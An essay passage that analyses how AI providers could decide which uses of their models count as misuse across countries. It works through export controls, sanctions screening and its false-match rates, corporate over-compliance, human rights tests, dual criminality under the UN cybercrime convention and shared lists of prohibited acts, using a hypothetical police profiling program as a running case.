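A provider in country C sends a finished program to the contractor in country A. Even if using a hosted model is not an export, sending the program abroad may be one. Country C's officials would first check the control list and probably not find the program there. It matches names in booking records that the police already hold, so it doesn't break into anything, and control lists rarely include ordinary database software.

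The program appears from the network address to be going to B, but the end user is A's police, and the end use is to pick out members of an ethnic minority. If C were in the EU, the provider might need a licence once it was aware that the police intended the program for repression. That assumes the program counts as a surveillance tool under EU law, which covers items specially designed for covert surveillance. A lawyer could argue either way about whether software that analyses travel bookings meets that definition.

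The provider's knowledge would also matter, and it may not be able to tell the end use from its logs if the work arrives as separate database tasks. Under a rule like BIS's, a provider that saw warning signs and chose not to look further would be in a worse position than one that had seen none. That gives providers some reason to investigate flags, but also an uncomfortable reason to collect less information.

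The newest AI export rules would not cover the case. Writing the program takes far less computing power than the American threshold, and China's draft does not control foreign customers' use of a model through an API. Both governments wrote these rules mainly to protect their own security, which the passengers on A's watch-list don't threaten.

An end-use test rightly requires the contractor to address what the police will do with the program, and to whom. But C's officials would decide the answer, and they could approve the export because A is an ally.

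## Sanctions screening: judging a use by who the user is

Export officials have to work out what a buyer will do with an item, but companies applying sanctions mostly don't. A government publishes a sanctions list of people and organisations it forbids companies to deal with, and companies check their customers against it. If a customer is on the list, the purpose of the deal makes no difference, so a loan for a new kitchen is forbidden just as a loan for a missile factory is.

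The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main American sanctions list, and the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) enforces financial sanctions in Britain. Their joint guide, *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026), explains what a full US listing means. Americans may not deal, directly or indirectly, with a listed person's property, including contracts and other intangible assets. This rule applies to American citizens wherever they are, everyone in the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. Foreigners may not cause an American to break the rules, and the United States can also penalise foreigners for doing business with listed persons.

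An AI subscription is a contract, so an American provider generally has to refuse a listed customer unless an exemption or a licence applies.

### From a list to a decision

Banks have screened customers for decades, usually in four steps:

1. The bank loads the lists of every government whose sanctions it must follow, with each person's aliases, addresses and dates of birth.
2. Software compares the names of customers, and of the parties to each payment, with the names on the lists. It gives each pair a similarity score, often from 0 to 100.
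3. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 85, the software raises an alert.
4. An employee compares other details, such as the date of birth, and either clears the alert or freezes the account and reports it.

The software needs a score because the same name can appear in several spellings. Methods that tolerate small differences are called fuzzy matching. A common one counts the letters a program must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, show how this can go wrong. "Mellat Ins. Co." is the same company as "Mellat Insurance Company", but they differ by 11 edits out of 24 characters, for a score of 54. "Mellot Insurance Corp." is a different company, but it needs only five edits and scores 79. With a threshold of 75, the software would flag the wrong company and miss the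 right one. Expanding the abbreviations first would fix this example, but no set of corrections like this covers every name.

In its handbook, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, criticises firms whose screening rules are so narrow that they match only exact names or so wide that they generate large numbers of false alerts.

Bank of Scotland missed a customer on the British sanctions list because his passport spelled his name differently. According to the consultancy Comsure, the passport spelling changed some letters, added another and left out his middle name. The bank processed 24 forbidden payments worth about £77,000, and OFSI fined it £160,000.

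An AI provider would have more trouble with the last step. A bank has usually seen a customer's passport, but a provider may have only an email address and a payment card, which are little help to a reviewer trying to tell a listed person from a namesake.

### Companies that a listed person owns

Sanctions would be easy to avoid if a listed person could act through a company. OFAC therefore also blocks any company in which listed persons together own 50% or more, even if the company itself is not listed.

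Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* reproduces OFAC's example of how this works in two steps. Listed person X owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B. OFAC treats A as blocked because X owns half of it, and then treats B as blocked because A owns half of B, even though X's economic share of B is only a quarter. If A cut its stake in B to 49%, the rule would no longer apply to B.

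The EU and Britain count control of a company as well as ownership. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2037* (Council of the European Union, 2025) added definitions of both to the EU's main list of people sanctioned over the war in Ukraine. Ownership means holding 50% or more of a company or having a majority interest in it. Examples of control, which are not exhaustive, include the power to appoint most of the board, the right to use the company's assets, and dominant influence in practice without a formal right to it. Britain requires one listed person to hold more than 50% or to have control, while the United States adds up the shares of all listed owners, according to Morgan Lewis' *OFAC and OFSI Issue Joint Comparative Overview of US and UK Sanctions* (2026).

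The next table applies the three tests to invented companies. In these examples, all three lists name both X and Y, and X and Y act independently.

| Who owns or runs the company | United States | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X owns exactly 50%, without control | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| X and Y own 30% each, without control | Covered | Covered, because EU guidance adds their shares | Not covered |
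| X owns 20% and can appoint most of the board | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

A company can therefore be a lawful customer in London but not in New York, even when both governments have listed the same people.

Software can add up ownership percentages if it has good records, but it can't easily establish who controls a company. OFSI's *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) explains that the British test is meant to catch people who hide behind complicated company structures, trusts or proxies. The call drew 42 responses. O'Kane (2026), in *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control*, reports that firms found it costly to judge control on limited information and considered the legal tests unreliable. An AI provider that sells thousands of small subscriptions could hardly afford to investigate each customer's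 shareholders.

### How accurate screening is

Software vendors publish impressive figures for their own products, but independent tests are scarce. Allen and Hatfield, of the US Federal Reserve Board, compared language models with fuzzy matching on 260 company names and 429 addresses from OFAC's lists. They paired each one with an exact copy, an unrelated entry, a plausible variant and a confusingly similar but different entry. They used GPT-4o to help write the variants. Four larger models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, then scored all 2,756 pairs.

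Over thresholds from 80 to 95, the language models produced 92% fewer false matches on average than the best fuzzy method and caught 11% more true ones. Their results also depended less on the choice of threshold, because most of their scores were close to 0 or 100, while fuzzy methods gave similar scores to true and false variants.

The main drawback of using a language model was that it was slow. It took almost half a second per pair, while fuzzy methods completed 400 pairs in about seven thousandths of a second. Comparing one customer with 20,000 listed names, one at a time, would take the model about two and a half hours. Allen and Hatfield tried a cascade, in which they used fuzzy matching to decide pairs that scored below 45 or above 98 and the model to decide those in between. This cut the running time by 45% with almost no loss of accuracy.

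The test left out people's names, and all ten countries in it use the Latin alphabet. Names transliterated from Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Persian are the most common on OFAC's lists and probably the hardest to match. Newer models are stronger, but they would still need to be tested on such names before anyone relied on the 92% figure for those names.

Some data companies already use language models this way. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a system for finding duplicate entries across watch-lists. One model decides whether two entries refer to the same person, and another looks for reasons to distrust the decision. If the models disagree, a human reviews the entries.

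The FCA tests the screening systems that firms use by giving firms invented customer data to run through them, as the trade association UK Finance explains. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 90% of alerts identified the right party when names matched the British sanctions list exactly, and 75% did when the spelling varied slightly. These percentages cover only the alerts raised, so they don't show how many listed names raised no alert.

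Some of the failures were basic. A title such as "Sir" could lower a name's match score below the threshold. Some systems ignored one-word names by default, although many Indonesians have only one name. Others couldn't process names above a certain length. Several firms had to ask their software supplier why a name had not matched.

Human review could be slow and could miss real matches. About 44% of firms cleared name alerts within one working day on average, but more than a quarter took three to five days. A provider that suspended accounts during a review that long could leave innocent users without service for most of a week. At one bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped a mandatory step and missed a link to a listed shipowner.

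### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false flags when violations are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations with an AI model break a rule, and the monitor catches 95% of these violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. It then flags 95 violations and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right.

| What changes | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
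|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The monitor catches every violation | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| It raises 92% fewer wrong flags | 95 | 800 | 11% |
| It wrongly flags only 0.001% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Violations are 100 times as common | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |

Catching the last five violations barely changes the result, because harmless conversations far outnumber violations. Reducing wrong flags helps much more. The third row uses the improvement from Allen and Hatfield, but half of the pairs in their test were true matches, which are much rarer in real traffic.

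Human review doesn't fully solve the problem either. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 840 hours to check them all. If they judged 99% of the flags correctly, they would confirm 94 of the real violations but also about 100 false flags, so more than half of the users they punished would have done nothing wrong.

Real screening has a similar imbalance. The FCA found that 95% of the British firms that reported automated or repeat screening in 2024–25 had identified no true matches among their clients since 2022. Every client alert these firms resolved in that time was therefore false, unless they cleared someone by mistake. The screening may still have deterred listed people from opening accounts, which an alert count can't measure.

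Name matching wrongly flags the same people repeatedly, rather than users at random as the calculation assumes. A man who shares his name with a listed arms dealer can set off an alert at his bank, his airline and his AI provider, and again each time one of them updates its list.

### Why companies refuse too much

Companies often refuse more than the law requires to avoid penalties, a practice called over-compliance. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty under the main American sanctions statute was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so a provider that expected the maximum fine would lose money on that customer if the chance of a violation were above about one in 1,600. This calculation leaves out the customer's loss from being refused. OFAC seldom imposes the maximum for a small mistake, but an investigation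 would also cost the company money.

### Sanctions on court officials

In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people involved in certain International Criminal Court investigations of Americans and US allies, including Israel. The United States used it first against the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft confirmed that it had disconnected a sanctioned official but said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

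Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that American companies such as Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. He booked a hotel in France through Expedia, which cancelled the reservation within hours and cited the sanctions. None of these companies accused him of misusing its service.

American law forbids American companies to serve a listed person without permission, so these refusals were not necessarily over-compliance. Some sanctions programmes exempt personal communications, as OFAC and OFSI note, but a company must work out whether an email or chatbot account qualifies, and closing the account is cheaper. A European company that dropped a judge for fear of losing its American customers would be a clearer case of over-compliance. But if it used an American payment network, it might not be able to keep him as a customer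 anyway.

The United States had sanctioned 17 persons under the order by the time it listed the whole court in October 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). OFAC issued four general licences the same day. One authorises certain transactions for "telecommunications and enterprise software" (Mr. Sanctions, 2026), so an AI provider that serves the court has to establish whether its product qualifies. Thorne's *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) had already examined what sanctions could mean for the court's use of AI and digital evidence. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three judges are suing to overturn both the order and the sanctions against them.

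The EU has not sanctioned the judges, and most of its member states helped elect them. An American monitor that flagged a judge's name as a match on the US sanctions list would be correct under American law, even if the judge had only asked for help with a birthday speech. A European reviewer would have no legal reason to object to the judge or the speech.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery at Vadinar in western India. The Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, just below the American ownership threshold. On 18 July 2025 the EU put Nayara itself on a sanctions list, so the sanctions applied regardless of the size of Rosneft's share. India's foreign ministry responded that India does not recognise unilateral sanctions.

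Four days later, Microsoft cut off Nayara's staff from Outlook, Teams and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. It argued that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of EU sanctions, that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, and that it had paid for its licences and could no longer reach its own data. By 30 July Microsoft had restored the services and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running.

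EU sanctions bind EU companies and business done in the EU. They don't automatically bind an American company's sales in India, but they could apply if a subsidiary or data centre in the EU supplied the service. EU law forbids companies to give "economic resources" to a listed person, and it was arguable whether email counts as one. Microsoft restored the services while Nayara was still on the EU list, which suggests the law had not clearly required the suspension, though Microsoft may also have found a lawful way to continue or decided to accept the risk.

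Nayara's employees lost their email because of who partly owned their employer and where its oil came from. Nobody alleged that they had misused Outlook. A provider that applied the EU list worldwide would have refused them, while one that applied only Indian law would have served them. A monitor's perfect match on the name "Nayara Energy" doesn't settle whether the EU's list should govern an office in India.

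### Anthropic's ban by ownership

Companies can also write their own identity rules. Anthropic already refused to serve users in certain countries, including China. On 5 September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies from those countries, wherever the organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A software firm in Singapore with a majority owner in Shenzhen, for example, could no longer use Claude for any purpose.

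Anthropic said such companies had continued to reach its services through subsidiaries abroad. Its main concern was that authoritarian governments can legally require companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence agencies, and that a company may be unable to refuse even if it operates elsewhere. Anthropic also warned that the companies could use Claude to support foreign militaries or train competing models on its outputs. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

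The concern about competing models had some basis. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. But the accounts also show why a ban based on ownership is weak. The companies Anthropic most wanted to exclude had reason to lie about who they were, and the ban cut off subsidiaries that disclosed their real owners.

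Another objection is that states other than China can also compel companies to help them. Section 702 lets American agencies require American companies to help them monitor foreigners, so a French customer could distrust an American provider on similar grounds. Anthropic could reply that courts supervise the use of the American law and that people can challenge it publicly. That difference is important, but excluding people because of it requires a judgment about political systems, and the people excluded had no part in making that judgment.

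The ban also offended some people at Anthropic. Yao Shunyu, a researcher, wrote that he left for Google DeepMind partly because he strongly disagreed with the company's statements about China, which had included calling it an adversarial nation. The ban applies to organisations, so a Chinese citizen living in Canada could still open an account. This makes it less sweeping than the American order of June 2026, which was based on each user's nationality.

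A ban on specific acts, such as military work or training rival models, would have spared the harmless subsidiaries. Anthropic could reasonably reply that it can't see what a customer later does with a model's answer, or what a government later demands from the customer. This argument is strongest for a large AI company whose parent has close ties to the Chinese military and much weaker for a Singaporean maker of restaurant software, but the 50% rule applies equally to both.

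### What a rule about identity can settle

A rule about identity can settle a case when the conversation contains no evidence of harm. Suppose a weapons smuggler on a sanctions list asks for help with his tax return. The request is harmless, but the help may save him money that he can spend on weapons. A monitor that looked only for harmful requests would have no reason to stop him, but one that also checked users against the sanctions list would.

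The provider can also check identity before the user types anything and without reading private messages, which suits arrangements where business customers keep their own records. Reviewers in different offices will usually agree on whether a verified customer is the person on a list, although they might disagree about whether a request amounts to repression.

But the people who wrote the list have already made the disputed judgment. The United States listed the judges because it objected to their cases, and the EU listed Nayara because of its part in the Russian oil trade. When governments disagree about whether to list a customer, knowing who he is doesn't help a provider choose between them. Conduct rules also depend on someone's values, but a user can comply with them by changing what he asks for. Guillou couldn't comply that way because the rule was against serving him, whatever he asked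 for.

Identity rules can therefore be unfair to several groups. People who share a listed person's name can be mistaken for that person. A listed person can lose services that have nothing to do with the reason for the listing, and employees can lose services because their company's owner is listed, even if they have never met the owner. These harms are easier to justify when the list is short, the danger is serious and the provider can't detect the harmful use in any other way, but few of those conditions held for a judge's hotel booking.

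### Screening the police contractor

If country C had put A's police on its sanctions list, the provider would have to refuse the contractor's request, whatever the software does. It would also have to refuse to help the police with payroll. If C used an ownership rule like OFAC's and A's police owned 60% of the contractor, C would treat the contractor as listed too. A privately owned contractor might not be on any list, but a ban on indirect dealings would still prevent the provider from supplying the police through it.

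If C had listed nobody involved, the contractor would pass screening. The provider would then have to look at the request itself to discover that the software flags members of an ethnic minority. A listing by B would matter only if B's sanctions bound the provider or the provider had chosen to apply B's list.

The contractor's program also screens names, so it will make the same mistakes as a bank's software. If only a few of the millions of travellers are on the list, most of the passengers it flags will be the wrong people. The police can question or detain those passengers, who, unlike a bank customer mistaken for someone else, may never learn that a name match was the reason.

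## Standards that several countries could share

Almost every rule tested so far comes from one state or one company, so people elsewhere can object that they had no say in it. A standard that many states have already accepted would partly answer that objection. The broadest candidate is international human rights law. Another is dual criminality, the rule that one state helps another pursue a case only if the act is a crime in both. The narrowest is a short list of acts that nearly every state forbids.

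### Four tests from human rights law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, has more than 170 parties, including the United States, Russia and every EU member. China has signed but not ratified it. Article 17 protects people against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy and correspondence. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information "regardless of frontiers".

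States may limit both rights. Under Article 19, a limit on expression has to pass tests that lawyers usually divide into four:

1. Legality: a published law must allow the limit, and it must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids.
2. Legitimate aim: the limit must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Sparing a government embarrassment is not on the list.
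3. Necessity: the limit must actually serve that aim, and no milder measure would do.
4. Proportionality: the damage to the right must not outweigh the benefit.

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits "arbitrary" interference with privacy but does not list the grounds on which interference is allowed. The UN Human Rights Committee, the 18 experts who monitor the covenant, interpreted the word in *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), a case about Tasmania's ban on sex between men. It held that any interference with privacy must be proportionate to its aim and necessary in the circumstances.

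Suppose three of the 5,000 people at a protest burn a car, and police want to read the private messages of everyone who attended. A statute allows it, and public order is a legitimate aim, but the plan fails the necessity test because the police could seek only the three suspects' messages.

### Whether companies should apply these tests

The covenant binds states, not companies. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should respect human rights, but the principles aren't legally binding. Kaye (2018), then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, built on them in a report on social networks, recommending that companies apply human rights standards at every stage of their work. Global Partners Digital (2018), a group that supported the idea, quotes his proposal that companies write into their terms "the same standards of legality, necessity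 and legitimacy" that bind states.

Kaye argued that human rights law would help companies to "counter authoritarian demands". A social network that refuses to delete insults to a head of state can cite its own terms, but the government may reply that a foreign company's terms don't bind it. If the government has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the network can instead cite Article 19, which protects freedom of expression and does bind the government.

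The legal scholar evelyn douek is more sceptical. In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021), she asks why "legendarily growth-obsessed companies" so quickly welcomed a body of law that its supporters meant to constrain them. One unflattering answer is that it constrains them very little. Terms like "necessary" and "proportionate" are so open to interpretation that a company can use them to defend most of its decisions, making those decisions look more principled than they were.

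*Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) summarises Brenda Dvoskin's example of how loose Article 19 is. The European and Inter-American human rights systems have contradictory rules on prior restraint, which means stopping speech before anyone can receive it, and Article 19 is compatible with both. An AI monitor that blocks an answer before the user sees it does something close to prior restraint, so Article 19 alone may not settle whether the monitor should block it.

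The tests also suit companies poorly. A company can't pass a law, has little basis for judging another country's national security, and may make millions of decisions a day. Di Stefano (2024), in *The “Limits” of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, responds to part of this problem by noting that human rights law began as a set of rules between states and individuals but now also serves as a framework for business conduct. Sander, another legal scholar, separates the content of a platform's rules from the process around them, such as transparency and oversight. I think Sander's distinction is the better reply to douek because a company can publish its rules and explain a ban even when lawyers disagree about what Article 19 requires.

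### The Oversight Board and a rap video

Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, uses these tests in its decisions. One of its cases began in January 2022, when London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a clip of a drill rap track, saying it might provoke retaliation between gangs. Meta's reviewers decided that a reference to an earlier shooting was a veiled threat, and the company removed the clip from Instagram.

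In November 2022 the Board overturned the removal. It accepted that preventing violence was a legitimate aim, but it criticised Meta for giving users too little explanation of how it handled police requests. It also found too little evidence of a credible threat to make the removal necessary. According to police figures the Board obtained, the force asked platforms to review or remove drill music 286 times in one year, and the platforms removed something in 255 of those cases.

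The police had relied on Meta's own rules, as Europol does in its referrals. The human rights tests let the Board question that arrangement without deciding whether the rapper had broken British law. But a monitor has only seconds to decide, while the Board took about ten months from the police request and had legal submissions and expert advice to help it judge a single short video.

### The contractor's software under the human rights tests

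Matching named suspects against travel bookings might pass all four tests, if country A has a clear public law and someone independent reviews the watch-list. Flagging members of an ethnic minority would very probably fail, because it treats thousands of people as suspects without evidence against them, and country A could take the milder step of matching only the watch-list. The covenant also requires equal protection of the law. Country A could declare an emergency and suspend Articles 17 and 19, but even then the covenant forbids measures that discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion.

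A provider that followed the tests could therefore help with name matching but refuse to add the column that identifies the minority, which is more precise than refusing all police work. But the monitor could hardly reach this answer alone, because the log doesn't show whether A's courts review the watch-list or whether the police have tried anything milder. The tests are more useful to people who write usage policies or review hard cases than to a classifier.

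States wrote the covenant, which gives it more authority than any company's policy. But the Human Rights Committee's interpretations of it are not strictly binding, and states dispute them. The United States has long held that the covenant doesn't bind it outside its own territory, a position the committee rejects. On the American view, the covenant would not restrict an American agency's surveillance of someone in Lyon, a case that Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits also fail to cover.

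### When both countries call it a crime

Dual criminality requires much less of states. Both must punish the act in question, but they don't have to agree on what a good law looks like. If a man empties a stranger's bank account with a stolen password, it doesn't matter that one country calls this computer fraud and the other calls it theft. If he insults a king and only one country punishes that, the other can refuse to hand him over.

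The UN General Assembly adopted a Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024 that relies on this rule in several places. The Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) reproduces the treaty, which treats different kinds of help differently:

| Help that one state requests from another | Must the act be a crime in both? |
|---|---|
| Extraditing a suspect | Yes, unless the requested state's law allows it to waive this |
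| Searching for stored data and handing it over | Only if the requested state insists |
| Preserving data until a fuller request arrives | Generally no, though states can reserve a right to refuse for crimes the treaty doesn't define |

The third row matters to AI providers because their logs may soon disappear. A state could ask another to have a user's conversations preserved for at least 60 days, and the second state would usually have to agree even if no one had yet established that the user's act was a crime there. The provider would then hold the records of someone who might have done nothing wrong under local law.

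### The dispute over "serious crime"

The convention defines about ten offences, including hacking, online fraud and child sexual abuse material. But states can also use it to exchange electronic evidence of any "serious crime", even one that doesn't involve a computer. It defines a serious crime as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

When the treaty was still a draft, Human Rights Watch (2024) objected that this definition sets no limits on the kind of conduct, so a state can make anything a serious crime by raising the sentence. Civil society groups raise the same concern in epicenter.works' *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime*, noting that many governments punish criticism of the government, peaceful protest and same-sex relationships with sentences long enough to meet the definition.

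The UN's convention on organised crime, adopted in 2000, already used the same four-year threshold, and the Council of Europe's *Provisions of the draft UN treaty* compares the two treaties. But the older treaty generally applies to serious crimes only when they cross borders and involve an organised criminal group, so it would seldom cover a lone blogger. The new treaty has no such requirement for sharing evidence.

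Defenders of the treaty can point to its grounds for refusing legal assistance. A state may refuse if the act isn't a crime under its own law, if helping would harm its essential interests, or if it has substantial grounds to believe the aim is to punish someone for their ethnic origin, religion or political opinions. Under another article, nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights.

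These safeguards mostly allow a state to refuse a request without requiring it to. Suppose X punishes insults to its president with five years in prison and asks Y for a dissident's conversations with a chatbot. If Y doesn't punish such insults, it can refuse. If Y has the same law and is also hostile to the dissident, dual criminality doesn't block the request, because the act is a crime in both countries. The rule therefore offers some protection against a bad law only when the other country doesn't have the same one.

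The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect. As of 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatures but only three ratifications, according to Propp (2026) in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to the Dutch government's treaty record, Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Russia, China, Britain and the EU have signed, but the United States has not, so the treaty would not oblige it to obtain records from American AI companies. The United States does belong to the older Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has 82 members, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

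### Dual criminality as a rule for monitors

A provider could borrow this idea and treat a use as misuse only if it is a crime both where the user is and where the people it affects live. In the five-act model, a monitor that blocked only what all three states forbid would block nothing. Under this rule, it would at least block act b when a user in state A directed it at someone in state B, because both states forbid it.

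But the contractor's software would pass. A permits it, so it isn't a crime in both A and B, however many passengers from B it flags.

Dual criminality works better as a limit on what the provider hands to the police. Suppose B opens a criminal investigation and asks C for the provider's records. Only B's and C's laws matter for this request, so A's permission doesn't count. C can order the provider to produce the records if it also punishes this kind of ethnic profiling, and can refuse if it doesn't. In either case, B couldn't use the treaty to make A extradite the contractor, because what he did isn't a crime in A.

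The provider could close the account under its own policy but volunteer the user's conversations to a foreign police force only if the act is a crime in both countries. A report to the police needs firmer grounds than a breach of the provider's terms, and a crime in both countries would provide them. Each country's legislature decides what is a crime under its own law, so no new body has to write a definition.

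### Acts that nearly every state forbids

A common list of misuses would work like the list rules in a usage policy, except that states would back it. A monitor could apply it without guessing the user's country, which is a major practical advantage.

Existing treaties already contain much of the material for shared standards. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each have around 190 parties, which promise never to develop or keep such weapons. Because those treaties are addressed to states, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, which requires every state to pass laws that stop private persons and groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Few prohibitions have wider agreement among governments.

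Agreement gets thinner once a treaty has to define its terms:

| Subject | What the treaty forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Agents in types or quantities with no peaceful justification | Which research is peaceful |
| Chemical weapons | Toxic chemicals, except for permitted purposes | How far police may use them, since riot control is a permitted purpose |
| Child sexual abuse material | Making, sharing, seeking or possessing it | Whether invented children and written stories count |
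| Hacking | Intentional access to a system "without right" | Whether the hacker must have defeated security or had a dishonest aim |
| Intimate images | Sharing a private sexual recording of an adult without consent | Fabricated images, which probably aren't recordings at all |

The last three rows come from the cybercrime convention, which leaves gaps in its coverage of AI-generated material. A state may limit the offence on child sexual abuse material to depictions of "an existing person", but the children in AI-generated images usually don't exist. A state may also exclude text, including text written by a chatbot. The article on intimate images probably doesn't cover a fake nude made from a woman's holiday photograph, because the image was never "private at the time of the recording".

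Two of the first three members rejected or narrowed parts of the list before it applied to anyone. Qatar, the first to ratify, declared in February 2026 that it was not bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images. It said they contradicted Islamic law, its national legislation and its social and cultural values. This doesn't mean that Qatar permits child abuse. The article on child sexual abuse material lets states exempt some consensual private images, for example, and Qatar may have objected to implications of that kind, but it didn't give its specific objections in the declaration. Azerbaijan narrowed the hacking offence to people who get past security measures with a dishonest aim.

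These disagreements are mostly about borderline cases. Cultivating a pathogen to spread it at a railway station, or trading photographs of a real child's abuse, is illegal practically everywhere. A provider can go further in its own policy and prohibit, for instance, depictions of the abuse of fictional children, as long as it doesn't present that prohibition as a rule every country shares.

### Terrorism and the word that states can't define

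Terrorism seems an obvious candidate for a shared standard, since no government openly supports it. States have agreed on treaties against particular terrorist acts, including hijacking aircraft, taking hostages and bombing public places. They have also agreed on a description of terrorism for the purpose of cutting off its funding. The 1999 convention on terrorist financing covers acts meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or put pressure on a government.

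But UN negotiators have worked on a comprehensive convention on terrorism since the 1990s without finishing it. They disagree mainly about whether it should cover people fighting a foreign occupation and how it should treat the acts of regular armies. Some governments still call people terrorists whom others consider resistance fighters. Some also apply the word to peaceful opponents, whom none of these treaties would cover.

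A shared list could name specific acts instead of using labels such as "support for terrorism", which require each reviewer to decide which groups count as terrorist. A monitor can recognise "instructions for bombing a crowded place" in a conversation, and reviewers in different countries will mostly recognise it too.

### How technology companies chose whose terrorists to list

Technology companies share a database for finding terrorist content, but each applies its own rules about what to delete. They share it through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. When a member finds a terrorist video or image, it can add the file's digital fingerprint, called a hash, so that other members can look for copies. A match doesn't oblige a member to delete anything.

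The members had no accepted definition of terrorism to decide what could go in the database, so they initially limited it to material connected with organisations on the UN Security Council's consolidated sanctions list. This was sensible for companies that didn't want to decide for themselves who counted as a terrorist. Its weakness was that the Council's terrorism listings cover al-Qaeda, Islamic State, groups linked to them and the Taliban, but not white supremacists who act alone.

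In March 2019 a man killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) then created a procedure for attacks in progress, which let members add hashes (digital fingerprints) of footage made by the attacker or an accomplice, whoever they were, to its shared database. In 2021 it announced that the database would also cover attackers' manifestos and publications that carry a terrorist group's branding.

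The scope came to depend less on who made the material and more on what it was. This closed an obvious gap, but it also moved authority from the Security Council to a forum that companies run. Governments sit on the forum's advisory committee but do not control the database. AI providers who wanted a shared list of misuse would face the same choice between a narrow list with UN backing and a more useful one they wrote themselves. Their technical job would also be harder, because a hash finds copies of a known file, and most requests to a chatbot are new text.

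### The contractor and the common list

The contractor's software is on none of these lists because it isn't a weapon, doesn't break into anything, and contains no forbidden images. A monitor that checked only for acts that are forbidden everywhere would not flag it.

Nearly every state has promised not to discriminate by race, but states agree that racial discrimination is wrong far more readily than they agree that they are doing it. The UN's 1965 convention against racial discrimination has about 180 parties, including China, Russia and the United States, and its definition covers ethnic origin. A would still say that its software protects public safety and that the minority has links to a separatist group. China would presumably say something similar about its policies in Xinjiang. An entry on racial discrimination would therefore need someone to judge each case, which the short list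 was supposed to avoid.

Treaty negotiators have the best claim to write a common list of misuses, because governments can then ratify or reject it. But treaties are slow, and countries attach reservations to them, as described above. Meanwhile, a provider can adopt the parts that are already settled.

### What governments are proposing now

Britain wants its 2027 G20 presidency to produce a new international agreement on AI, which it calls the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should be a force for good and "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

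The announcement covers misuse only in that last phrase, and it doesn't define "bad actor". OpenAI has treated a Chinese police official as a bad actor while supplying the Pentagon, and Beijing might see the Pentagon as the bad actor instead. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. If so, leaving the term vague may help to get signatures, but a monitor can't apply a term that hasn't been defined. The British government's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those could be more specific.

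The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is between the US government and six AI companies, and no foreign government is a party to it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. These are rules about how a company supervises itself. An auditor could confirm that a provider enforces its usage policy carefully without asking whether the policy forbids the right things.

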